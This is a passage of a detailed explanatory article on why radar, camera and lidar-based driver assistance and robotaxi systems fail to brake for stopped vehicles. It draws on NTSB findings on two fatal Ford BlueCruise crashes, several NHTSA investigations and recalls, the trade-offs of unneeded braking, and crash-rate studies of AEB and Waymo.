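In the Michigan tests, Autoware received the exact position and speed of every object around it. A car on the road has to estimate these from radar echoes and camera images. If the estimates are wrong, the car may not brake at all, even if its brakes and control law are good. Vehicles from several companies have failed this way, usually when the vehicle ahead was standing still.

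### From an echo to a brake request

A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, which gives the distance to an object. The echo's change in frequency (the Doppler shift) gives the closing speed directly. Radar measures direction less precisely. An error of one degree misplaces an object 100 m away by 1.7 m, or about half a lane.

Radar has difficulty distinguishing a stopped vehicle from other stationary objects. From a car travelling at 30 m/s, a stationary car, a bridge, a road sign and a drain cover all have a closing speed of 30 m/s. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s has a closing speed of 10 m/s, so it stands out. Height would distinguish the stopped car from the bridge, but many car radars measure height poorly or not at all. The angle is also small. The underside of a bridge 5 m above the road is less than 3 degrees above a bumper-mounted radar's horizontal at 100 m, and about half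 that at 200 m.

A camera is better at telling a car from a bridge. Software searches each image for shapes it has learned to classify as vehicles. It can also estimate the TTC without knowing the distance, because the TTC equals the vehicle's width in the image divided by the rate at which that width grows. For a stopped car 100 m ahead of a follower at 30 m/s, the TTC is 3.3 s, so the car's image widens by 3% in a tenth of a second, or about one pixel if it is 30 pixels wide. At night the image may contain little more than two red lights, or a faint reflection if the lights are off. According to the NTSB, the Mach-E's manual warns that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night.

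Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, day or night, and detects a solid object in the way even if the software can't classify it. Heavy rain, fog and spray make it less effective, and fewer pulses hit a distant object than a near one. Most robotaxis have lidar, but the Mach-E does not.

Fusion software then matches the data from the different sensors and assigns each object a level of confidence. Suppose that only one in 1,000 stationary radar echoes from ahead comes from a stopped vehicle in the car's lane. A system that braked for every such echo would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. If a camera recognises 90% of stopped vehicles and mistakes one in 10,000 other objects for a vehicle, a system that braked only for echoes the camera confirmed would be right about 90% of the time. But the car would drive into the 10% of stopped vehicles that the camera misses, even though the radar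 detected them.

The software also has to determine which lane the object is in. On a curve of radius R metres, a vehicle d metres ahead in the same lane is about d²/(2R) metres to the side of a line pointing straight ahead from the follower. One of the two BlueCruise crashes happened on a curve that had a radius of 1,746 m before roadworks tightened it. At 100 m, a car in the same lane would have been at least 2.9 m off that line, and the lanes there were 3.4 m wide. Software that underestimated how sharply the road curved could have put the car in the next lane.

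Next, the software predicts where the object will be over the following seconds and estimates whether the paths will cross. It then decides whether to warn the driver, brake gently or brake hard. Each response has its own threshold, and systems usually require more certainty before they brake, because a mistaken emergency stop can cause a crash behind, while a mistaken chime is only a nuisance.

All of this takes time, and speed reduces the time available. Suppose the sensors can first confirm a stopped vehicle at 100 m and the car can brake at 9 m/s². At 20 m/s the car needs 22 m to stop, so the software has 3.9 s to complete all the steps. At 30 m/s it has 1.7 s, and at 33 m/s (74 mph) only 1.2 s. If darkness cuts the confirmation distance to 60 m, or a cut-out reveals the vehicle at that distance, the software has 0.3 s at 30 m/s, and at 33 m/s the car can't stop in time.

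### San Antonio

The two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 are the best-documented recent failures of this kind. In both, the driver was supposed to be watching the road.

At 9:48 pm on 24 February, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 75 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was dry, straight and lit, and the Honda was visible from 1,300 feet (396 m) away, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact, which killed the Honda's driver.

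The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit, which investigators think may have contributed. In its preliminary account, the NTSB cited a witness who said that neither the Honda's tail lights nor its hazard lights were on. Police video later showed a hazard light flashing after the crash, and a laboratory found a stretched filament in one rear bulb, a sign that the bulb was lit at impact. The NTSB concluded in its final report that at least some of the lights were probably on.

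The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. The car's driver-monitoring camera had triggered alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, and his glances at the road totalled either 0.4 s or about 1 s (the NTSB gives both figures). The monitoring system still classed him as attentive, because its five-second timer restarted whenever it detected a forward glance of 0.2 s or more.

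Much less is known about what the Ford's sensors detected. The airbag module shows that AEB was switched on but never requested braking. The BlueCruise module, which should have stored the fusion data and camera images, recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power could explain this, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, so it still had some power. Investigators therefore can't say whether the radar or the camera detected the Honda.

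### Philadelphia

The second crash is better documented. At 3:16 am on 3 March, a Ford Mach-E was travelling north in the left lane of Interstate 95 at 71 to 72 mph, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra and the Elantra driver was getting out when the Mach-E hit the Elantra without braking, killing both men.

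Shortly before, a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars. Five times a second, the Ford's BlueCruise module recorded the vehicle that the fusion software had selected as the lead. The right-hand column gives the actual distance to the Elantra, estimated from the Ford's speed.

| Time before impact | Lead vehicle in the fusion record | Distance to the Elantra |
|---|---|---|
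| 2.0 s | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right | 64 m |
| 1.8 s | Moving, 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right | 57 m |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | 51 to 19 m |
| 0.4 s | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 13 m |
| 0.2 s | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 6 m |
| 0 s | Stationary, at the bumper | 0 m |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, by then in the centre lane just beyond the Elantra. The NTSB estimated its speed at 48 or 49 mph from the recorded TTC. The record then shows no lead vehicle for more than a second, although the Elantra was stopped in the lane ahead. The module stored data from only the two seconds before the crash, so investigators couldn't determine when the Genesis had changed lanes or how long it had hidden the Elantra.

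The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 s, too late to be useful, and nobody knows whether the warning reached the driver. The system never requested AEB.

### Why one sensor was not enough

The Ford's fusion software rated its confidence in a detected vehicle from 0 to 5, and AEB required a 5. The rating was 0 throughout the Philadelphia record, even when the Elantra was 8 m away. The forward camera reported no threat and no blockage. An image from one second before impact shows a car about 100 feet (30 m) ahead, with what looks like a person beside it. The car was therefore in the camera's view, and the system probably failed to recognise it or to judge it a threat.

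Since the camera had reported no threat, the NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 s most likely came from radar. It adds that the system may not have considered a radar signal alone enough for emergency braking, because radar can mistake a bridge for an obstacle. This fits Ford's description of the system, which needs high confidence from the two sensors together. The explanation is still an inference, because the module did not store the radar's data.

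A lower threshold would have helped little. If AEB had started braking when the Elantra was first detected and reached 1 g within 0.2 s, the Ford would have slowed by only about 7 or 8 mph before impact. The more serious failure was that the fusion record contained no stationary vehicle until the Ford was about 15 m away.

The NTSB's braking calculation for the new American standard shows how much earlier the detection had to come:

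- At 62 mph (27.7 m/s), the car covers 5.5 m in the 0.2 s that the brakes take to build up.
- Stopping from 27.7 m/s at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) takes another 39 m.
- The total is about 45 m, or 146 feet.

A car travelling at 74 mph (33.1 m/s) that starts to brake at the same point covers 6.6 m while the braking force builds up, and has about 38 m left. Full braking over that distance slows it to 42 mph if the brakes have no effect during the build-up, and to 38 mph if their force rises steadily. The NTSB gives 39 mph. About 1.4 s before impact, the Philadelphia Ford was 45 m from the Elantra and its fusion record showed an empty lane.

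The investigators also conclude from the Ford's results in track tests that, at the 45 mph limit, its systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a slower approach would have given the software time to identify the Elantra from further away. With detection at 15 m, even immediate full braking from 45 mph would have reduced the impact speed only to about 24 mph.

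### Ford's position and the probable causes

Ford told investigators that it would not expect current AEB systems based on radar and camera to have enough confidence to brake for a stationary target at high speed, in darkness and with nearby vehicles manoeuvring. It said that its approach to false detections was consistent with the industry's. ACC did not respond either, because both cars were above its 65 mph limit for responding to stationary vehicles.

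The NTSB largely accepts this, concluding that both crashes were probably beyond what the Ford's collision avoidance systems could do. However, it did not test current systems itself, relying instead on Ford's statements and on the consumer tests of the time, whose top speeds were far lower. The investigation therefore doesn't show whether another manufacturer's radar and camera could have identified the stopped cars in time. The owner's manual was little help to drivers, because it described AEB as able to detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed and warned only generally that darkness could reduce its performance.

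In both cases the NTSB names the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause:

- In San Antonio, the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too much on the automation. The system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane.
- In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and was probably distracted by a phone. Driving about 27 mph over the limit contributed, and so did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise operate without its speed-limit function.

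There is strong evidence that the driver in the Philadelphia crash had been drinking. Investigators estimate from a hospital test that her blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, above the legal limit of 0.08. It is less clear whether she was using her phone. A photograph from the monitoring camera shows her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel, but phone records show no call or text at that moment. The system logged her eyes as on the road for the full five seconds, but it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held between her and the road.

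The NTSB listed the missed detection as a contributing cause only for the San Antonio crash, although the data that prove a late detection come from the Philadelphia crash. This may be because of the weight the NTSB gave to speed in Philadelphia.

Its recommendations to Ford include keeping AEB on whenever BlueCruise is active. That would close a gap in the design, but AEB was already on in both of these cars. The recommended changes to driver monitoring address the crashes more directly, because they would make the system add up repeated short glances away from the road and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight.

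### openpilot

NHTSA's defect investigations start with a preliminary evaluation, which means the agency suspects a defect but has not yet confirmed one. If the concern remains, the agency upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall.

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26007 into comma.ai, which sells a windscreen-mounted device for cars people already own. The device runs openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that can steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the inquiry covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and 11 others were injured in four of the five.

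The agency has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and its early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". But a device can be on without controlling the car, as 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out. In some car models, openpilot controls both steering and speed. In others, it only keeps the car in its lane, and the manufacturer's own ACC does the following and braking. Investigators therefore have to establish which system was responsible for slowing the car in each crash.

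Investigators also have to identify the software, because anyone can modify openpilot and publish their own version, known as a fork. NHTSA wants to know whether the drivers were using one (Castillo, 2026, *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*). In February 2026, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, hit an emergency vehicle stopped on the road. In its crash report, comma.ai wrote that the device "appears to have been running" third-party software.

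IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, identifies the fork as FrogPilot. It also links the crash to one described by Louisiana police, in which a RAV4 hit an empty, marked police car standing in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two back-seat passengers in the RAV4 died. The match looks convincing but rests on similar details, not an official identification. If the match is right, the other fatal crash killed one person. Lambert found four of the five crash reports in NHTSA's public data, including the Louisiana one, so the fifth report probably covers the other fatal crash.

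comma.ai had not answered TechCrunch's request for comment when IT之家 published its report. The company's website already warned that vehicles standing still in the lane could affect openpilot's cruise control, and that the software deliberately limits how hard it can brake. This second limit matters even when detection works. If a system could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², for example, it would have to start 129 m before a stopped vehicle to stop from 30 m/s, compared with 50 m at 9 m/s². The company tells drivers to be ready to take over at all times, but NHTSA also quotes its marketing, which promises "hands free driving for the car you already have".

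The case was still a preliminary evaluation in early October 2026, and 汽车商业评论 stresses that the agency had reached no final conclusion.

### Avride

An ADS doesn't rely on a human to detect the vehicle ahead, though during testing a person often sits at the wheel as a safeguard. Such an operator was on board in all 16 crashes of Avride's robotaxis in Dallas and Austin that led to preliminary evaluation PE26003. The evaluation opened on 6 May 2026 and covers an estimated 200 vehicles. Avride has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber since December 2025.

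NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes several kinds of failure. Some of the vehicles changed lanes into the path of other cars or directly into them. Others did not slow for slow or stopped vehicles ahead, did not avoid vehicles entering the lane, or hit stationary objects that partly blocked it. The document doesn't break down the 16 crashes by kind of failure, so it isn't clear how many were rear-end collisions. The crashes damaged property and caused one alleged minor injury.

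The agency has watched video of every crash, so the vehicles' behaviour is better established than in the openpilot case, but the reason for it is not. A car that fails to slow for a stopped vehicle may have missed it, assigned it to the wrong lane, expected it to move off, or planned to pass with too little room. NHTSA suspects "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", which describes how the cars drove but doesn't identify a software fault. The opening document contains no response from Avride and doesn't explain why the operators failed to prevent the crashes, although supervising an ADS has much in common with supervising BlueCruise.

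### Tesla at emergency scenes and in poor visibility

Similar crashes, in which Teslas repeatedly hit vehicles at emergency scenes, had already led NHTSA to open a long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, in August 2021. *Tesla autopilot nhtsa crash investigation emergency vehicle*, a news report from 2022, says that most of these crashes happened after dark, at scenes with warning lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. Such equipment helps people notice a scene, but it also makes a parked vehicle look less like the back of an ordinary car, which may have made recognition harder. The crashes alone don't prove that it did.

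Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the software's checks on the driver's attention. The change did not directly improve the detection of stopped vehicles. In April 2024, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had done enough, after crashes involving cars that already had the new software, according to Weatherbed's *Tesla autopilot nhtsa investigation recall software fix*.

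Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also driver assistance, despite its name, and relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to remove radar from its system in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when glare, dust or fog degrades the camera image. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either didn't detect that visibility was poor or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

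Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a lead vehicle or never detected it. A camera-only system has no radar to fall back on when sun glare blinds the camera, but radar doesn't help if the software needs the camera to confirm the echo, as in the Philadelphia crash.

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company has said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the problem with glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

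On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to NHTSA (2026), the next stage will assess whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond. This will only partly address the camera's failure to detect the vehicle ahead, because a timely alert makes the driver responsible for avoiding that vehicle but doesn't improve the camera's detection.

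### Detecting a vehicle but predicting its motion wrongly

Two recalls of driverless cars show that a system can measure a vehicle's position accurately and still hit the vehicle. Both involved ADS fleets with lidar, radar and cameras, and each company identified the fault itself.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus had pulled out from a stop ahead of the car and then slowed to a halt. The car's software had earlier tracked both halves of the bus and identified it as a vehicle that bends in the middle. Once the rear half blocked the view of the front half, the software continued to predict the front half's path and assumed that the rear would follow it. The car responded to this prediction while the rear half was stopping directly ahead, and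 so it braked too late.

A small error in the predicted speed of the vehicle ahead can leave a car too little room to stop. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 15 m behind a bus. If the software predicts that the bus will continue at 5 m/s, the deceleration required to avoid a collision is only 0.8 m/s². If the bus has stopped, the required deceleration is 3.3 m/s², which is still easy to achieve. But if the car continues at 10 m/s for one more second, the gap shrinks to 5 m and the required deceleration rises to 10 m/s², more than most tyres can deliver.

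Cruise changed the software within days and filed a recall of 300 vehicles with NHTSA. In its recall report, Cruise attributed the crash to inaccurately predicting how articulated vehicles move. The company said it had found no other collision with the same cause.

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling. The pickup faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The collisions caused minor damage and no injuries.

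According to Waymo's recall report, the software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup persistently pointed in a different direction from the truck towing it. A vehicle's orientation is normally a good guide to where it will go next, but this pickup's orientation was misleading for as long as the tow continued. Waymo updated its cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and filed a recall for 444 vehicles in February.

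Two human drivers who met the same odd-looking load might well have reacted differently, but both Waymo cars ran the same software and made the same mistake. Shared software also makes repair quick, since one update corrects every car. In both recalls, however, the explanation comes from the company that wrote the software, and no independent investigation as detailed as the NTSB's has tested either account.

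## Unneeded braking and the record of rear-end crashes

A car that brakes on weaker evidence could avoid more stopped vehicles, but it would also brake more often for shadows, signs and bridges. Ford designed the Mach-E's ACC with this risk in mind, and carmakers cite it when arguing against the American AEB standard. The strength of their argument depends on how often cars brake unnecessarily and how often the vehicle behind then hits them, and neither rate is well known.

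### Why false alarms outnumber emergencies

Suppose a car passes 20 stationary objects per mile, such as signs, parked cars and drain covers, and once in a million miles approaches a vehicle it would hit without automatic braking. Over a million miles, it has 20 million chances to brake unnecessarily and one chance to brake when it needs to. The table shows three invented settings of the braking threshold.

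| Threshold | Emergencies missed | Harmless objects that trigger braking | Correct brakings per million miles | Unneeded brakings per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 1 in 1 million | 0.98 | 20 |
| Middle | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 0.90 | 2 |
| High | 40% | 1 in 100 million | 0.60 | 0.2 |

At the middle setting, the software misclassifies only one in 10 million harmless objects, yet it brakes unnecessarily more than twice as often as it brakes for a real emergency. A driver covering 12,000 miles a year would experience unneeded braking about once in 40 years, so most drivers would never notice the problem. But a million such cars would brake unnecessarily 24,000 times a year, enough to bring regulators many complaints.

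The best threshold setting depends on how often unneeded braking causes a crash, so two engineers who agree on every figure in the table could still choose different settings. If one in 50 unneeded brakings causes a crash, and every correct braking prevents one, the middle setting prevents the most crashes after subtracting those it causes, at 0.86 per million miles, compared with 0.58 for the low setting and 0.60 for the high one. If only one in 500 unneeded brakings causes a crash, the low setting is best, at 0.94.

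Automakers say the new automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard will cause more unneeded braking (Boigon, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The objection is plausible for a car with today's sensors, because stopping without contact from 62 mph requires deciding to brake while the target is still far away. But better sensors or software can reduce both unneeded and missed braking, so part of the dispute is about cost.

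### Steel plates and parked cars

The American standard includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick, like those that road crews lay over trenches. A car can safely drive over the plate, but it can return a strong radar echo. In the other, the car drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The car passes each test if AEB adds no more than 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) of deceleration.

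These tests catch a system that treats every strong echo or nearby car as an obstacle. NHTSA regards them as a baseline and expects manufacturers to deal with other causes of unneeded braking. Track tests also provide little evidence about rare events. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes unnecessarily less than once every 500,000 miles, a tester would need about 1.5 million miles of representative driving without a single unneeded braking event. Manufacturers can get that mileage by running new software in customers' cars without letting it control the brakes, and counting the times it would have braked.

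The tests apply only to AEB. Braking by ACC or partial automation can be just as sudden for the driver behind, and it has caused the most complaints so far.

### The American investigations

The investigation with the most serious alleged consequences per vehicle concerns lorries. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) opens engineering analysis EA25006 into Daimler Trucks North America, maker of the Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700. The reports describe AEB that misidentified an object and slowed the lorry when nothing was in its path. Of these reports, 24 allege a crash, 13 allege an injury and one involves a death.

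Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and reduce speed by 5 mph. That may be true of most events, but it may not describe the ones that ended in crashes. The three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system have similar failure rates, but the same lorry models have a significantly lower rate of claims when fitted with another supplier's system, Wabco OnGuard. This suggests that the cause is the design of the braking system rather than the way people drive these lorries.

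| Vehicles and model years | Estimated number | Reports | Reports alleging a crash | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freightliner Cascadia, Western Star 5700 (2017–2022) | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Engineering analysis, October 2025 |
| Honda CR-V (2017–2022), Accord (2018–2022) | About 3 million | 1,294 to NHTSA alone | 47 from all sources | Engineering analysis, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight (2019–2022), Passport (2019–2023) | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis, January 2025 |
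| Volkswagen Atlas (2019) | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | Engineering analysis, December 2024 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y (2021–2022) | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed, June 2026 |

The first four cases concern AEB. In the CR-V and Accord case, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) also reports 93 injury incidents. Owners alleged a crash in 31 of the complaints they sent directly to NHTSA and an injury in 50.

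Honda suggested that some Insight and Passport customers did not properly understand the system (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025), and Volkswagen suggested the same about some Atlas customers (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024). Many owners complained that dealers either could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. Some owners probably did overlook a real hazard, but a failed attempt to reproduce the fault proves little, because a car that brakes for nothing once in 10,000 miles has a 0.1% chance of doing so on a ten-mile test drive.

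The Tesla case concerns braking under ACC, Autopilot and FSD, which NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) expressly separates from AEB. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. That is a deceleration of between 1.5 m/s² (10 mph over three seconds) and 9 m/s² (20 mph in one second). Most drivers overrode the braking with the accelerator. Some of the braking in Tesla's data coincided with the company's removal of radar in mid-2021. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022, and the number of incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

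NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 because it had identified no collisions and the demonstrated hazard was low. It added that the closure does not rule out a defect. The absence of crashes makes sense if the drivers behind kept a reasonable distance. When a car slows by 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and the car behind brakes in the same way 1.5 s later, the gap shrinks by about 13 m. At 30 m/s, a driver with a 1 s headway has a 30 m gap and avoids a collision, but a 0.4 s headway leaves only 12 m, which is not enough.

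Tesla had 37 reports per 1,000 vehicles and Daimler had 1.4, but only the Daimler reports allege crashes. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of danger. It also depends on how manufacturers collect them, since nearly all of the Tesla reports came from the company's own records.

Crashes involving lorries show why switching AEB off isn't an easy solution to unneeded braking. In Ohio in 2023, a heavy lorry drove into stopped traffic, killing six people and injuring more than 40. The NTSB has recommended compulsory AEB for commercial vehicles since 2015.

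### Two Teslas stopped in live lanes

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 raised the more serious possibility that driver assistance could bring a car to a complete stop on a motorway. They became publicly known as driver-assistance cases only in August 2026, when the website Electrek matched them to crash reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* covers the first. At about 9:25 pm on 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry driver tried to avoid it but clipped its rear, pushing it into a second lorry. The Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. The Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know why the car had stopped.

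The second crash happened in clear weather just after 3 am on 31 October, on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A Ford F-350 pickup hit another stationary 2020 Model 3 across the full width of its rear, killing the Tesla's driver, according to *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026).

Tesla reported a speed of 0 mph and an engagement status of "Verified Engaged" for both crashes. According to Electrek, this status means Tesla confirmed from its own data that driver assistance was active. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) notes that Tesla redacted the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area in both reports. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD. Tesla did not respond to a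 request for comment before Gizmodo published *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*.

The engagement status does not explain why either car stopped. The reporting rule covers any crash in which the system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, and the car may have begun to slow before then. Electrek considers unneeded braking the obvious possible cause but accepts that a medical emergency could also explain the Florida stop, with the system holding the car in its lane. Autopilot is designed to slow the car to a halt if the driver keeps ignoring its warnings, so it could have stopped the car because the driver was already unconscious.

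The complaints in the closed investigation don't match these crashes well, because those cars slowed without stopping completely and their drivers pressed the accelerator. But the investigation covered only 2021 and 2022 models, so its finding of no collisions doesn't rule out the problem in a 2020 car. The recorded speeds, pedal positions, system messages and camera images from the minute before each stop would probably settle the question. Tesla says it holds data from both cars.

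### What American crash reports leave out

Tesla filed these reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has been in force since 2021 and requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. AEB is Level 0, so companies don't have to report a crash caused by unneeded AEB braking unless one of those other systems was also in use. NHTSA has to find such crashes through complaints and manufacturers' other records, as it did with Daimler.

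The rule allows companies to redact information but does not require it. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the June 2025 version lets companies claim confidentiality for the same three fields that Tesla withheld. Consumer Reports, a non-profit group that tests products, accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that an account of a crash on a public road rarely is.

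A company also doesn't have to report a crash until it has "notice" of it. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when NTSB investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars to monitor how BlueCruise worked, but the NTSB found that these data did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment. Consumer Reports wants any company that can receive data from its cars to be required to look for crashes.

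Comparing manufacturers by their number of crash reports is misleading. Electrek counts nearly 4,000 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in the federal data, but Tesla has many cars on the road, its customers use the system a great deal, and its cars send back more crash data than Ford's did. The NTSB found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and which sources they used, and concluded that the federal data are probably incomplete. The federal data also don't include the miles driven with each system on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

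### What AEB does to each end of the car

Crash rates from police and insurance records avoid some of these problems. To be useful here, they have to count striking and struck vehicles separately, because a car that brakes hard may hit the vehicle ahead less often but be hit from behind more often.

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS separated crashes in which a car struck the vehicle ahead from those in which it was struck from behind, using police reports from 22 states for 2010 to 2014. She compared crash rates per insured year, rather than per mile, for cars with optional AEB and collision warning and the same models without them. Cars with both systems struck the vehicle ahead 50% less often but were struck from behind 20% more often. Cars with only the warning struck the vehicle ahead 27% less often and were struck from behind 13% less often.

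If the two kinds of crash were equally common initially, 100 of each would become 50 and 120, a net reduction of 15%. Results for cars with warnings alone suggest that earlier, gentler braking by the driver in front helps the driver behind. The 20% increase doesn't show that the braking was unneeded, because a car that stops just short of a real obstacle also surprises the driver behind. Buyers who paid extra for AEB may also have driven on different roads from those who didn't, and systems have changed a lot since 2014.

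AEB still reduces how often newer cars hit the vehicle ahead. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, studied 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million police-reported crashes. It reported in 2025 that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023, compared with vehicles without it.

Large crash databases rarely include mileage, so researchers often use crashes in which a car was hit from behind to estimate how much it was driven. This works only if AEB has no effect on such crashes. If AEB increases them by 20%, a true 50% reduction in crashes in which the car hits the vehicle ahead would appear to be 58%. The overstatement is modest, but the method also hides any increase in cars being hit from behind, which is the harm that unneeded braking would cause.

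### No measured gain from partial automation

Partial automation has no comparable record of preventing crashes. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied BMW cars from 2013 to 2017 and the Nissan Rogue from 2017 to 2019. They compared vehicles that had partial automation with others of the same makes that had only crash avoidance features such as AEB. Neither insurance claims nor police-reported crashes gave convincing evidence that partial automation prevented additional crashes.

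The records show which equipment a car had, but not whether the driver was using it or how many miles were driven with it engaged. If drivers used partial automation for 10% of their miles and it cut crashes on those miles by 20%, total crashes would fall by only 2%, too little for such a study to detect reliably. A 20% increase would be equally hard to detect. The finding rules out a large overall benefit from these older systems, but they could still be slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than ordinary driving with AEB.

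### Waymo's record

Waymo has driven far enough without a human at the wheel to compare its ADS with human drivers by type of crash. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They compared the ADS with human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same cities, using police reports and state mileage figures for the human drivers.

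For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's rate of collisions between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Its rates were also significantly lower for several other types of crash, including those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Its rate of front-to-rear crashes was not significantly lower, though no type of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers. Waymo had more than doubled its driverless mileage by late 2025, so a comparison using the current total could reveal much more about rear-end crashes.

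A combined rate of front-to-rear crashes can hide a large drop in how often a car strikes others and a rise in how often it is struck. Suppose a human-driven car strikes another from behind 0.5 times per million miles and is struck from behind equally often. An automated car that strikes 90% less often but is struck 50% more often would be in 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.8 such crashes per million miles instead of 1.0. That 20% reduction would be hard to detect.

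Earlier figures from Waymo do show its cars being hit from behind more often than they hit other vehicles. The figures cover 6.1 million miles driven in Arizona in 2019 with trained operators on board, and 65,000 driverless miles. In all 14 rear-end collisions that occurred, another vehicle hit the Waymo car. Simulations of what would have happened if the operators had not intervened added two more. In one of these, the Waymo car hit a car that had swerved in front of it and braked hard for no apparent reason.

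The real collisions amount to 2.3 per million miles, about four times the national rate of police-reported rear-end crashes. The comparison isn't fair, because Waymo counted every contact, however slight, whereas NHTSA estimates that drivers never report about 60% of crashes that cause only property damage. City streets also have more stops per mile than the national road network. Waymo's cars seldom struck anyone from behind, but these figures don't show that others hit them unusually often.

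Insurance claims give the most favourable result. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, and Waymo compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with those expected from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had nine liability claims for property damage and two for injury, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. With only two injury claims, random variation alone means the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere between about 72% and 99%. Liability claims also leave out most crashes in which the other driver was at fault, including most of those in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

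### The driver behind and the car that braked

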